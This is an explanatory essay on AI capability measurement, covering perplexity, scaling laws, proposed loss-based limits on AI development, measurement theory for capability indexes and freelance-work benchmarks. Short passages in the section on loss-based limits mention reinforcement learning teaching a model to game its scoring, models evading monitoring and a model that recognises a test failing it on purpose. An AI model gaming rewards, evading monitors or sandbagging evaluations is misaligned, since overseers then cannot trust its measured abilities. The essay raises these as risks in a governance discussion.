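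Suppose a story begins "At breakfast she drank" and continues "hot black coffee", with each word a single token.

| Actual next word | Probability the model gave it | Negative natural log |
|---|---|---|
| hot | 1/8 | 2.08 |
| black | 1/4 | 1.39 |
| coffee | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| **Average (the loss)** | | **1.39** |

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here exp(1.39) = 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity". A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. If the model had given "coffee" a probability of only 1%, its loss would have been 2.69 and its perplexity about 15.

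### Prediction and compression

A model that predicts text well can also compress it well. Two computers running the same model can exchange text using short codes for the words the model rates as likely and long codes for the others. In Claude Shannon's information theory, the ideal code for a word with probability p is −log₂ p bits long. The three words above would take 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 bits, compared with about 47 if all 50,000 words in a vocabulary were equally likely. The average of 2 bits a word is the same as the loss of 1.39, which is calculated with natural logarithms instead of base 2.

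In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes pretraining as training a compressor on a very large body of data. In this view, other techniques mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining produces. This view is plausible because many patterns in text are hard to predict without the knowledge or skill behind them. To give "391" a high probability after "17 × 23 =", a model must either multiply or remember the answer. Finding a bug likewise helps a model predict how a programmer will fix it.

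Loss gives every token equal weight, so predicting whether an author will write "big" or "large" counts as much as predicting the answer to a sum. Suppose a new skill raises the model's probability for the right token from 1% to 90%, but matters for only one token in 10,000. The loss falls by 0.00045 nats per token. A model could therefore gain an important ability with almost no change in its loss, and it could also lower its loss by learning habits of style.

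### Scaling laws

In 2020 the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues, working with OpenAI, reported that loss falls smoothly as developers increase a model's size, its training data and its compute, the amount of calculation used in training. A common form of this scaling law is

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss and C is the compute. E is a floor that no amount of compute can get below, because text is partly unpredictable: the woman at breakfast might have drunk tea. Researchers estimate E, A and α from training runs. The table uses invented values, with a floor of 0.50, a starting loss of 1.00 and α = 0.1.

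| Compute | Loss | Fall from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.06 |

Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the gap between the loss and its floor by about 21%. Better algorithms and data can also lower the loss without more compute.

Developers can fit the formula to small training runs and predict the loss of a large one, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, still calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. However, the formula predicts only the loss, not which abilities the model will have.

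No one knows the floor for real text, meaning the lowest loss any model could reach. On the code that OpenAI uses, a fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would cover 37% of the distance to the floor if the floor were 0.50, and 58% if it were 0.65. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* that Pachocki accepts this uncertainty and thinks small improvements near the floor could bring large gains in intelligence.

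### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). It tests models from GPT-3.5 onwards on internal code that it keeps out of training. Because the code is private, contamination is less likely than with a public benchmark. The published figures cover 13 models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

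Pachocki links levels of loss to abilities, which 杨 lists. The last column gives the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model with each loss assigns to the correct token.

| Loss | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation, as in the first ChatGPT | 37% |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | Effective reasoning in written steps, which led to OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models | 40% |
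| Below 0.8 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics | Above 45% |
| About 0.76 | Solving a series of long-open mathematical problems | 47% |
| 0.68–0.70 (a projection) | New abilities that no one yet knows how to test | 50–51% |

Small differences in loss add up over a passage. A model with a loss of 0.76 gives a typical 100-token stretch of this code about 3 million times the probability that a model with a loss of 0.91 does.

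Loss has advantages over benchmarks. It requires no answer key or human baseline, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that it has remained useful as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Raschka finds that loss still correlates well with perceived real-world performance, although it measures prediction and not success at tasks.

The table of abilities is weaker evidence, because Pachocki matched the abilities to losses after the models existed. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), points out that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The projection for 0.68 to 0.70 includes no specific ability, so it would be hard to refute.

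Much of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also didn't show up in loss. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's loss figures differ little between the two models, which were released almost three years apart. Over the same period, the ECI rose from 126 to 152, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

### Why losses are hard to compare

Part of that flat stretch could come from a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 250, but the first model's tokenizer splits the file into 250 tokens and the second's splits it into 200. The first model then has a loss of 1.00 per token and the second has 1.25, so the second wrongly looks worse. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would give both models the same figure.

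GPT-4o's tokenizer has a larger vocabulary than GPT-4's, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. A larger vocabulary usually divides a text into fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token. If the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's loss of about 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.86 with the old tokenizer, a noticeable improvement on GPT-4's 0.91. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. The blog describes this as doubtful but possible, since OpenAI admits that its test uses only a small amount of code.

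Loss also depends on the text, so the same model can have a low loss on repetitive code and a high loss on poetry, which is harder to predict. OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own code, so a lower loss from one company doesn't mean its model is better. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Kaplan considers only the slopes of the two companies' loss curves comparable. Even that comparison is rough, because one company's code may contain more patterns for a better model to learn.

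Companies could make their figures comparable by testing every model on the same text and reporting the loss per character. The text would have to be newer than all the models, or some of them might have trained on it.

### Equal loss and unequal ability

Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't measure what models learn from reinforcement learning. His evidence is a set of models with similar losses but different scores on Anthropic's own capability index, which oaoage reports. The last column gives Epoch AI's public ECI scores.

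| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128–130 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Claude models | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet (October 2024) | | 133 | 134 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 142 |

GPT-4o and o1 differ by about 15 points on Anthropic's index despite almost identical losses. If o1 started from the same pretrained model as GPT-4o, their losses would have to match, because developers measure loss before the later training that made o1 a reasoning model. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. The ECI also shows both gaps, and its 90% intervals for GPT-4.5 and o3 don't overlap.

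Despite these examples, loss may still be informative when models have had similar training after pretraining. GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o are both general models without o3's training in long reasoning, so comparing them gives a better idea of what pretraining contributes. GPT-4.5 has the lower loss and an ECI score 7 to 9 points higher. This fits the view that loss is informative, although some of the gain may come from better later training, as GPT-4.5 is the newer model.

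The loss calculation measures how well a model predicts the next token immediately, so it leaves out what a reasoning model gains by writing many tokens of intermediate work before it answers. Pachocki acknowledges that such reasoning doesn't reduce perplexity, as overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how effectively they use extra output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If so, two models could predict the next word equally well and still differ greatly on a problem that needs twenty steps. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis for why the ECI has shown no speed-up in 2026 to match the one in loss.

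Loss can be a good measure of what pretraining has achieved, but it leaves out what the model learned afterwards, so in Messick's terms it underrepresents the ability of a finished model.

### The fixed-perplexity study

In November 2026, Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated how much models improve without any improvement in loss. It used 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026.

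Ivanov measured the loss of each model's pretrained version on web text, code and miscellaneous writing. All the text was newer than the models' training data, and an adjustment removed the effect of different tokenizers. Ivanov then fitted a linear formula:

ECI = constant + b × loss + c × release date

The coefficient c, the yearly rise in ECI among models with the same loss, was 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The formula accounted for 90% of the variance in ECI scores. Over the same period, the best open-weight score rose by 13.3 points a year, so the rate at fixed loss was 52% of the overall rate (95% interval 35 to 75%). A gain of 10 points takes about nine months at the overall rate and about seventeen months at the fixed-loss rate.

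Ivanov got much the same results with all three kinds of text. That partly answers another criticism of OpenAI's figures, that developers now train models on more code, so a lower loss on code could reflect a narrower improvement. But losses on individual datasets did not always agree so well, and OpenAI's figures come from a single codebase.

The study has several limits:

- **Few models.** Nineteen models from a small number of developers aren't nineteen independent observations. Restricting the analysis to one developer sometimes changed the estimate considerably, though 52% stayed within the error margins. Ivanov also left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it was too large for the available computer.
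- **An ambiguous time trend.** The release date stands for everything that improved apart from pretraining loss. That could include better reinforcement learning, but also tuning to the benchmarks in the ECI, which Epoch suspects is more common among makers of open-weight models.
- **An unusual period.** The data cover the first eighteen months or so of open-weight reasoning models, when developers were still finding easy gains from a new method. Later gains could be slower.
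- **Uncertain relevance to closed models.** Ivanov doesn't know whether the result applies to the leading closed models, especially if a limit on perplexity left later training as the main way to improve.

### Limits based on loss

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to monitor AI behaviour had reached a specified milestone, such as a new generation of tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning. According to 杨, Pachocki thinks that pretraining research could produce many breakthroughs in quick succession as early as 2027, partly because AI systems already contribute ideas to it, and that safety methods may not keep up.

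A limit on loss would cover some advances that a limit on compute would miss. If a better algorithm lets a developer train a stronger model without using more compute, the loss falls but the compute limit has no effect. For this reason, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, considers perplexity a much better measure than compute alone, though not necessarily the right one.

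Ivanov calculates that a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, if the open-weight result holds elsewhere. The slowdown could be larger than that if reinforcement learning works better on a stronger pretrained model, because its gains would then shrink once pretraining stopped improving. But developers would probably put more money and effort into later training, which would reduce the slowdown.

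Kaplan expects developers to make that shift and warns that it "may be a more dangerous path", as quoted in The Rupture Brief. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to satisfy the scoring procedure without doing what its developers wanted. According to Lorica, Anthropic also points out that developers could use the wait to find better training methods, and capabilities might then jump when the limit rose. These objections apply most strongly to a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki's proposal includes other measurements.

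Kaplan also argues that a developer could change the figure by rearranging the training or the format of the test. Under a limit, a company would want its model to look worse, the reverse of the usual incentive with benchmarks. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, because it gives that letter a probability of zero, however capable it is otherwise. An inspector would notice that trick, but might miss a subtler one, such as moving useful training text from pretraining to a later stage.

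Each company tests its own models on its own private code, so outsiders can't check the results. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan's post raises the possibility of placing outside evaluators inside the companies and suggests that scrutiny from regulators might deter manipulation. oaoage reports that Kaplan would also track overall capability, models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A capability index would include gains from reinforcement learning that loss doesn't measure, but it would depend on benchmarks. If a limit were based on the index, a developer could train a model to fail those benchmarks, or a model that recognised the test could fail on purpose.

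## Do equal gains in score mean equal gains in ability?

OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years, but progress on the ECI has not sped up to match. Two measures can rank models in the same order and still give different rates of progress, because the rate depends on how each scale spaces its numbers.

An invented program that sorts letters shows how this happens.

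| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Yearly gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters a minute | 20 | 30 | 45 | 10, then 15 |
| Seconds per letter | 3 | 2 | 1.33 | 1, then 0.67 |
| Logarithm of letters a minute | 1.301 | 1.477 | 1.653 | 0.176, then 0.176 |

Progress speeds up in the first row, slows in the second and stays steady in the third, though all three rank the years in the same order. Whether the program's ability is accelerating depends on which row best reflects that ability.

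The claim that ability is "accelerating" compares differences between scores, so it requires an interval scale. Claims that a system is "twice as capable" or that ability is "doubling every six months" also require a true zero, which only a ratio scale has. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classes leaderboard rankings as ordinal. Its example of an interval scale is a hypothetical capability score from item response theory. Psychologists have long disputed whether real scores of that kind have equal intervals.

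### Michell's objection

The Australian psychologist Joel Michell argues that psychologists assume intelligence is a quantity without testing the assumption. Michell (1997) counts an attribute as a quantity if its levels stand in ratios that real numbers can express. Length qualifies because two equal rods laid end to end match a third rod twice as long. Being able to rank the levels is not enough. For example, diamond scratches quartz and quartz scratches chalk, which ranks the three by hardness but does not show how much harder one is than another.

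On this view, psychologists must show that the attribute is a quantity and find a way to estimate its amount, according to the summary published with Kline's *Commentary on Michell* (1997). Michell (2000), in *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics*, accuses psychologists of skipping the first task and hiding the omission behind their own definition of measurement. Stevens defined measurement as assigning numbers by a rule, so any consistent scoring method counts as measurement. The mathematician Otto Hölder published exact conditions for a quantity in 1901, three years before Spearman's paper on general intelligence. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, complains that psychometrics courses still leave out these conditions.

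IQ is a clear case, because publishers could have fitted the norming sample's ranks to another curve instead of the normal one.

| Share scoring lower | IQ (normal curve) | A curve stretched at the top | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 84% | 115 | 120 | 84 |
| 98% | 130 | 144 | 98 |

The second step is the same size as the first in IQ points, a fifth larger on the stretched curve, and less than half as large in percentiles. We can't tell from the test answers which is right, because all three columns come from the same ranks.

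IQ remains useful despite this. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) points out that common statistical methods give similar answers when a scale is moderately stretched, and that many of their conclusions concern only order. The correlation between IQ and job performance would therefore change little. The shape of a relationship depends more on the scale. If income rose faster at high IQs, extra intelligence might be worth more there, or the IQ scale might compress large differences in intelligence into a few points.

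### Testing for a quantity

No one can lay two minds end to end, but an order can sometimes provide evidence of a quantity. Duncan Luce and John Tukey worked out how in 1964, in the theory of conjoint measurement. Suppose three people have these success rates on three kinds of question:

| | Hard | Medium | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| Ben | 40% | 50% | 75% |
| Cal | 60% | 80% | 90% |

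If success depends on ability plus the easiness of the question, Ben's lead over Ann in ability must be larger than the difference in easiness between medium and hard questions, because Ben does better on hard questions than Ann does on medium ones. Cal does better on medium questions than Ben does on easy ones, so Cal's lead over Ben must be larger than the difference between easy and medium. Cal's lead over Ann must then be larger than the difference between easy and hard, and Cal should do better on hard questions than Ann does on easy ones. But Cal scores 60% on hard questions and Ann scores 70% on easy ones. No amounts of ability and easiness can produce this table, even though Cal beats Ben and Ben beats Ann on every kind of question.

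Spearman's theory that a score is the sum of a general and a specific ability has the same additive form, so psychologists could test it the same way. In a review of a book by Michell, the statistician Cosma Shalizi agrees that psychologists have conspicuously failed to take up such problems.

Defenders of psychometrics point to the Rasch model, the version of IRT in which every question has the same discrimination. One more unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by 2.72 on every question, so equal steps in ability have a definite meaning. Data can also contradict the model, as the table above would. Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) argue in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological* that Michell's criticism applies to classical test theory but is largely irrelevant to IRT.

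Michell replied that the case for IRT as measurement rests entirely on an assumption about the pattern of people's errors. If test-takers never made a slip, each would pass every question below a certain difficulty and fail every question above it. Someone who passed the ten easiest questions would be better than someone who passed only the nine easiest, but their answers wouldn't show by how much. Removing all error from the test would therefore remove the information about the size of the differences between people, which is strange if ability is a real quantity.

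One answer, suggested by Lewis, is that a question with a perfectly sharp cut-off may not measure better, because it yields only a pass or a fail, whereas a gradual one yields a probability. This works only if the gradual change reflects ability and not noise such as tiredness. Even then, a good fit to the Rasch model would establish equal steps only in the odds of answering test questions correctly, not in intelligence. Michell later went further, in a 2012 passage that Marks quotes in *Psychology as a Natural Science*, calling it most plausible that the attributes psychometricians try to measure are "merely ordinal".

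### The assumed curve behind the ECI

Lewis makes the same case against measures of AI capability. Inferring ability from a score takes two steps, first from the score to the trait behind it, then from that trait to what people care about. Scores can still rank systems correctly when both steps are only approximate, but equal gains in score mean equal gains in ability only if both steps are almost exact.

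The ECI's intervals come from the logistic curve that Epoch assumes. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, which fitted their data about as well. It accounted for 86.8% of the variance in scores, compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve. But the two curves space models differently. The table shows this for a single benchmark, counting the first gap as 1 in each case.

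| Rise in benchmark score | Gain in capability, logistic curve | Gain in capability, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 73% | 1 | 1 |
| 73% to 88% | 1 | 0.65 |
| 88% to 95% | 1 | 0.3 |

The choice of curve matters less when dozens of benchmarks overlap, because a model that scores near the top of one usually scores in the middle of another. Lewis accepts that the overall picture would look much the same with another reasonable curve. ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks. Ranks would still be a poor measure of how fast models improve, because a company could climb a hundred places by releasing one large improvement as a hundred small ones.

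A more serious assumption is that the curve relating score to general capability has the same shape for every benchmark, whether it tests chess puzzles, science questions or programming, and differs only in difficulty and slope. If the shape changed gradually from easier benchmarks to harder ones, steady progress could look like acceleration, or the reverse. Without this assumption, the scores can be used only to rank models, not to measure how far apart they are.

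Even a perfect fit would not settle the spacing. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) explains that any strictly increasing transformation of an IRT ability scale fits the data equally well, provided that the question parameters change to match. For the ECI formula, let s = exp(C) and d = exp(D), where C is a model's capability and D a benchmark's difficulty. The formula becomes

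score = s^α / (s^α + d^α)

and every predicted score stays the same. Ho and colleagues found that the leading models gained about 0.55 units of C a year, which is a straight line. Over the same period s grew by 73% a year, which is an exponential. Benchmark results cannot show whether capability is C or s.

### A straight line and an exponential from the same results

Lewis finds the same relation between METR's time horizons and the plain percentage of METR's tasks that a model completes. The horizon roughly doubles with each extra 6 percentage points.

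An invented test shows why. Its ten tasks take people 1, 2, 4, 8 minutes and so on, up to 512. A model that completes the first five tasks gets a score of 50%, and its longest task is 16 minutes. A model that also completes the sixth gets 60%, and its longest task is 32 minutes. Each further task adds 10 points to the score and doubles the length of the longest task. If models complete one more task each year, their scores rise in a straight line, while the length of their longest task grows exponentially. The yearly gain is a real finding, since models could have stalled, but the shape of the chart depends on which measure it shows.

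Capability indexes also rise in step with the logarithm of the time horizon. In the data that Ho and colleagues used, a straight line from capability to log horizon accounted for 85% of the variance. abstatisticalconsulting, in *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, reports more than 99% for Anthropic's own version of the index, using values read off a chart. The formula from Ho and colleagues is

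horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The next table uses it to place two models on the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

| Model | Capability | Predicted horizon | Share of the gap, by capability | Share of the gap, by horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 0% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 2.16 | 30 minutes | 53% | 15% |
| o4-mini | 2.47 | 93 minutes | 83% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 100% | 100% |

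On one scale the halfway point is close to o1-mini, and on the other it is o4-mini.

Lewis takes METR's 50% time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, this 426-minute increase would be a larger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which would be very odd for a single version step. Measured in doublings, the step is about 1.3, compared with about 6.2 from GPT-4's 4 minutes to Opus 4.5.

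The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is very wide, and at an 80% success rate the step is only about 40% as large as all earlier progress. But the same oddity arises with any quantity that doubles regularly, because its latest doubling adds as much as all its earlier growth. Going from 8 to 16 adds 8, as did going from 0 to 8. Over any period longer than one doubling, the quantity gains more than in all the time before. Someone could accept this conclusion and argue that people perceive capability on a roughly logarithmic scale, as they do loudness.

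Lewis prefers to attribute the exponential growth to the tasks. As a problem gets harder, the time people need may multiply instead of rising by equal amounts. A child who has to work out a multiplication might take ten times as long as an adult who remembers the answer, but that wouldn't make the adult ten times as intelligent. Studies of response times tend to find that changes in ability or difficulty multiply or divide the time taken, rather than adding or subtracting a fixed amount. If so, a steady rise in ability would produce exponentially growing time horizons. The evidence makes this plausible, but it cannot rule out that ability itself is growing exponentially.

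### Epoch's defence

Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, so a 10-point rise should in theory be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. It doesn't claim that every other measure rises linearly with ECI. When the index launched, for example, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon.

The defence is sound for odds on a given benchmark, where equal gains in score multiply the odds of success by the same factor, wherever the model starts. That factor differs between benchmarks. A 10-point gain multiplies the odds by 2.2 on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

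The little evidence there is suggests that people don't find equal steps in score equally impressive. In a version of the analysis that included older models, Ho and colleagues put GPT-3 at 1.01, GPT-4 at 1.62 and GPT-5 at 2.61. The second jump is over 60% larger than the first, yet many people found it less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, or that sparse data made the older scores unreliable. Lewis thinks the spacing simply reflects the statistical model's assumptions.

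A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* argues that the index is more likely than log time horizon to be linear in AI progress because it uses more, and more varied, data. Varied data does reduce the influence of any one benchmark's quirks, but none of the benchmarks has a unit of ability, and combining them cannot create one.

Companies already base judgements on the spacing between scores. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026) considers whether the model could automate AI research. *Overview*, a summary of that document, reports that the trend in Anthropic's index became between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on the date chosen for the break. Anthropic attributed the change to human research and judged, with less confidence than before, that the model had not crossed its threshold. These ratios don't depend on the index's zero or unit, but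 the 1.86-fold acceleration would disappear if each point near the top represented 54% as much ability as a point lower down. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that outside estimates of the same model's score on Epoch's index, which uses different benchmarks, are in line with that index's trend.

### Scales with a unit from outside the test

The best argument for time horizons is that an hour is a real unit with a true zero, and employers pay for work by the hour. A manager can make some use of the news that a model has gone from one-hour to two-hour tasks, but can do little with a 5-point rise in ECI. However, doubling the time horizon means that the tasks are twice as long, not that the model is twice as able. Nguyen and Fithian set a separate requirement that equal steps on such a scale represent equal steps in difficulty. The flat stretch they found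 between 2 and 30 minutes shows that METR's scale doesn't fully meet this requirement.

Money is another outside unit, and Lewis considers economic measures the least bad because they are closest to what people care about. The amount a buyer is willing to pay for an upgrade shows what it is worth to that buyer, whatever its size in points. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds a quality-adjusted price index for AI services, using a capability score estimated from benchmarks. The score's zero and unit are arbitrary, but changing them doesn't affect the index. If buyers pay $2 more for 10 extra points, doubling every score means they pay $2 more for 20, and each model's estimated price stays the same. A nonlinear change to the scale could still affect the index, unless the price formula changed to match. Prices also depend on competition, so a model can become cheaper without becoming less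 capable. One commenter on Lewis's post noted that Anthropic's revenue, if extrapolated, would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, tries to build a ratio scale from the theory of computation. The test-taker has to continue a sequence such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro". The rule is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". An item's difficulty, in bits, is

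difficulty = cost of describing the rule + log₂(steps needed to apply it)

using the cheapest rule that works. A small language model supplies the cost of each description, given the visible part of the sequence: likely wording costs few bits and unlikely wording costs many. A rule that costs 20 bits and takes 1,024 steps has a difficulty of 20 + 10 = 30 bits, and a systematic search would need up to about 2³⁰, or a billion, steps to find and run it. Across twelve models, success fell as difficulty rose (a rank correlation of −0.79), and the ability scores correlated 0.76 with the ECI.

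This scale has a zero and a unit that don't depend on the other test-takers, but it does depend on the language model used to count the bits. The difficulty is also only an upper bound, since someone might find a rule that takes fewer bits. The scale also doesn't settle the dispute about spacing. Going from 30 to 60 bits doubles the difficulty in bits but makes the search about a billion times larger, and we can't tell from the theory which of these corresponds to twice the ability.

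Thermometers once had a similar problem. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, so thermometers that gave the same readings at two fixed points gave different readings in between, until physicists had a theory of heat they could use to correct them. Lewis hopes for something similar in AI but expects it to be harder, because AI measures differ in the whole shape of the trend they show and share few fixed points.

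### What an order can answer

Many of the questions people ask about AI can be answered without a scale that has equal intervals. A scale that only ranks performance is enough to show which of two models is better, whether a model has passed a human baseline, and whether this year's best model beats last year's. It also shows how long one company takes to catch up with another. If one company reaches in March 2026 the level that another reached in January 2025, it is 14 months behind on any scale that preserves the order. Some gaps can also be ranked. The gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 must be larger than the gap from GPT-4 to o1, because o1 ranks between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

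The ranking of models is fairly consistent across methods. *Messier* (2026) fitted a Rasch model to results on individual tasks, and the resulting scores for 74 models had a rank correlation of 0.84 with their ECI scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* finds an average rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and uses ranks because the relations between benchmarks are not linear.

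Researchers can also measure falling compute requirements with little more than a ranking of models by capability, but less precisely. Ho and colleagues estimated how fast better methods reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given capability. Their main estimate, about sixfold a year, assumes that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. They also grouped models into narrow bands of capability and looked for later models that reached the same band with less compute. This check barely depends on the spacing between bands. Its median estimate was about tenfold a year, but individual estimates ranged from twofold to 400-fold.

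An order is enough to make a forecast and later check it, such as that the letter-sorting program will reach 100 letters a minute, but not to work out when that will happen. The program will take another 3.7 years if it keeps gaining 15 letters a minute each year, but only 2 if its speed keeps rising by 50% each year.

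## Do test scores predict performance on real work?

An employer considering an AI model for a job can use a test's scores if models with higher scores do the job better, which is criterion validity, and the employer knows how high a score the job requires. The scale doesn't need equal intervals. For both people and machines, the strength of the relationship between scores and performance depends on how researchers measure job performance.

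A good criterion for validating a test would be work that someone paid for, chosen without regard to what models can do. People who know what a client would accept should judge the whole product, because an incomplete one, such as two-thirds of a floor plan, can be useless. The work should also be separate from the test being validated. Even then, the criterion would cover only part of most jobs, because using a computer is just one of their many tasks, as Mollick (2026) points out in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*.

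### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety developed with the company Scale AI, comes closest to this ideal. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 finished freelance projects from 23 fields, such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. They left out jobs that depend on talking to the client or working in a team.

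In one project, the client wants a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company and supplies only a recorded voiceover. In another, the client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a client would accept the AI's work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

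In October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5% (6 of the 240 projects). Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the failures and incomplete or malformed work in 35.7%. In 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% (38 projects) for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) later reported 41.3% (99 projects) for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, the typical random error in a score of 41.3% is about 3 percentage points, so luck can't explain the rise.

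But better software and larger budgets explain some of the improvement. By the time of the Fable 5 test, agents had up to 24 hours for each project and could use more than 30 professional applications. A second agent criticised the work, and the first revised it until the second approved it or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 a project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. The combined result is the relevant one for hiring decisions, because an employer would also use the best available software, but it overstates how much the models themselves improved.

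### Comparing the gains with benchmark gains

GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on other tests than its 21%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, and OpenAI also reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. Harder tests give lower scores, so the difference doesn't show that the benchmarks are invalid. A better check is whether models that gain on benchmarks also gain on the freelance projects. The table uses Epoch's ECI scores, the two newest of which come from Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

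| Model | ECI | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150 | 1.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 169 | about 21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | about 21% |

Models with higher ECI scores also complete more freelance projects. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the odds of completing a project rose about 15-fold over 19 points of ECI, or roughly 15% a point. By the ECI formula, one point raises the odds of success by 8% on WeirdML and 23% on ARC-AGI. The freelance projects therefore behave much like another hard benchmark, and ordinary test scores help predict performance on them. The evidence is thin because it rests on a few models whose software and budgets differed. Paid freelance projects are also among the 59 benchmarks in the ECI, so the index isn't a fully independent predictor.

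Test scores predict performance on real work less well among the leading models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, observes that Fable 5.2 barely beat Opus 5.5 on some benchmarks, although Fable's automation rate is almost twice as high. Opus 5.5 stayed ahead on GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, two tests in which a judge rates finished work, so even measures of work can rank the same two models differently.

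Task length is a worse predictor of success on these projects than the ECI. The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken the professionals, and found that models did no worse on the longer ones. The models could not transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. An employer therefore can't use a model's time horizon to decide which of these projects to give it.

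### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tested models on the work of its own staff. In the October 2026 round, which Mantell and Stewart describe, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas:

- graphic design
- short research reports
- interactive data tools
- research on AI data centres
- research design

Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

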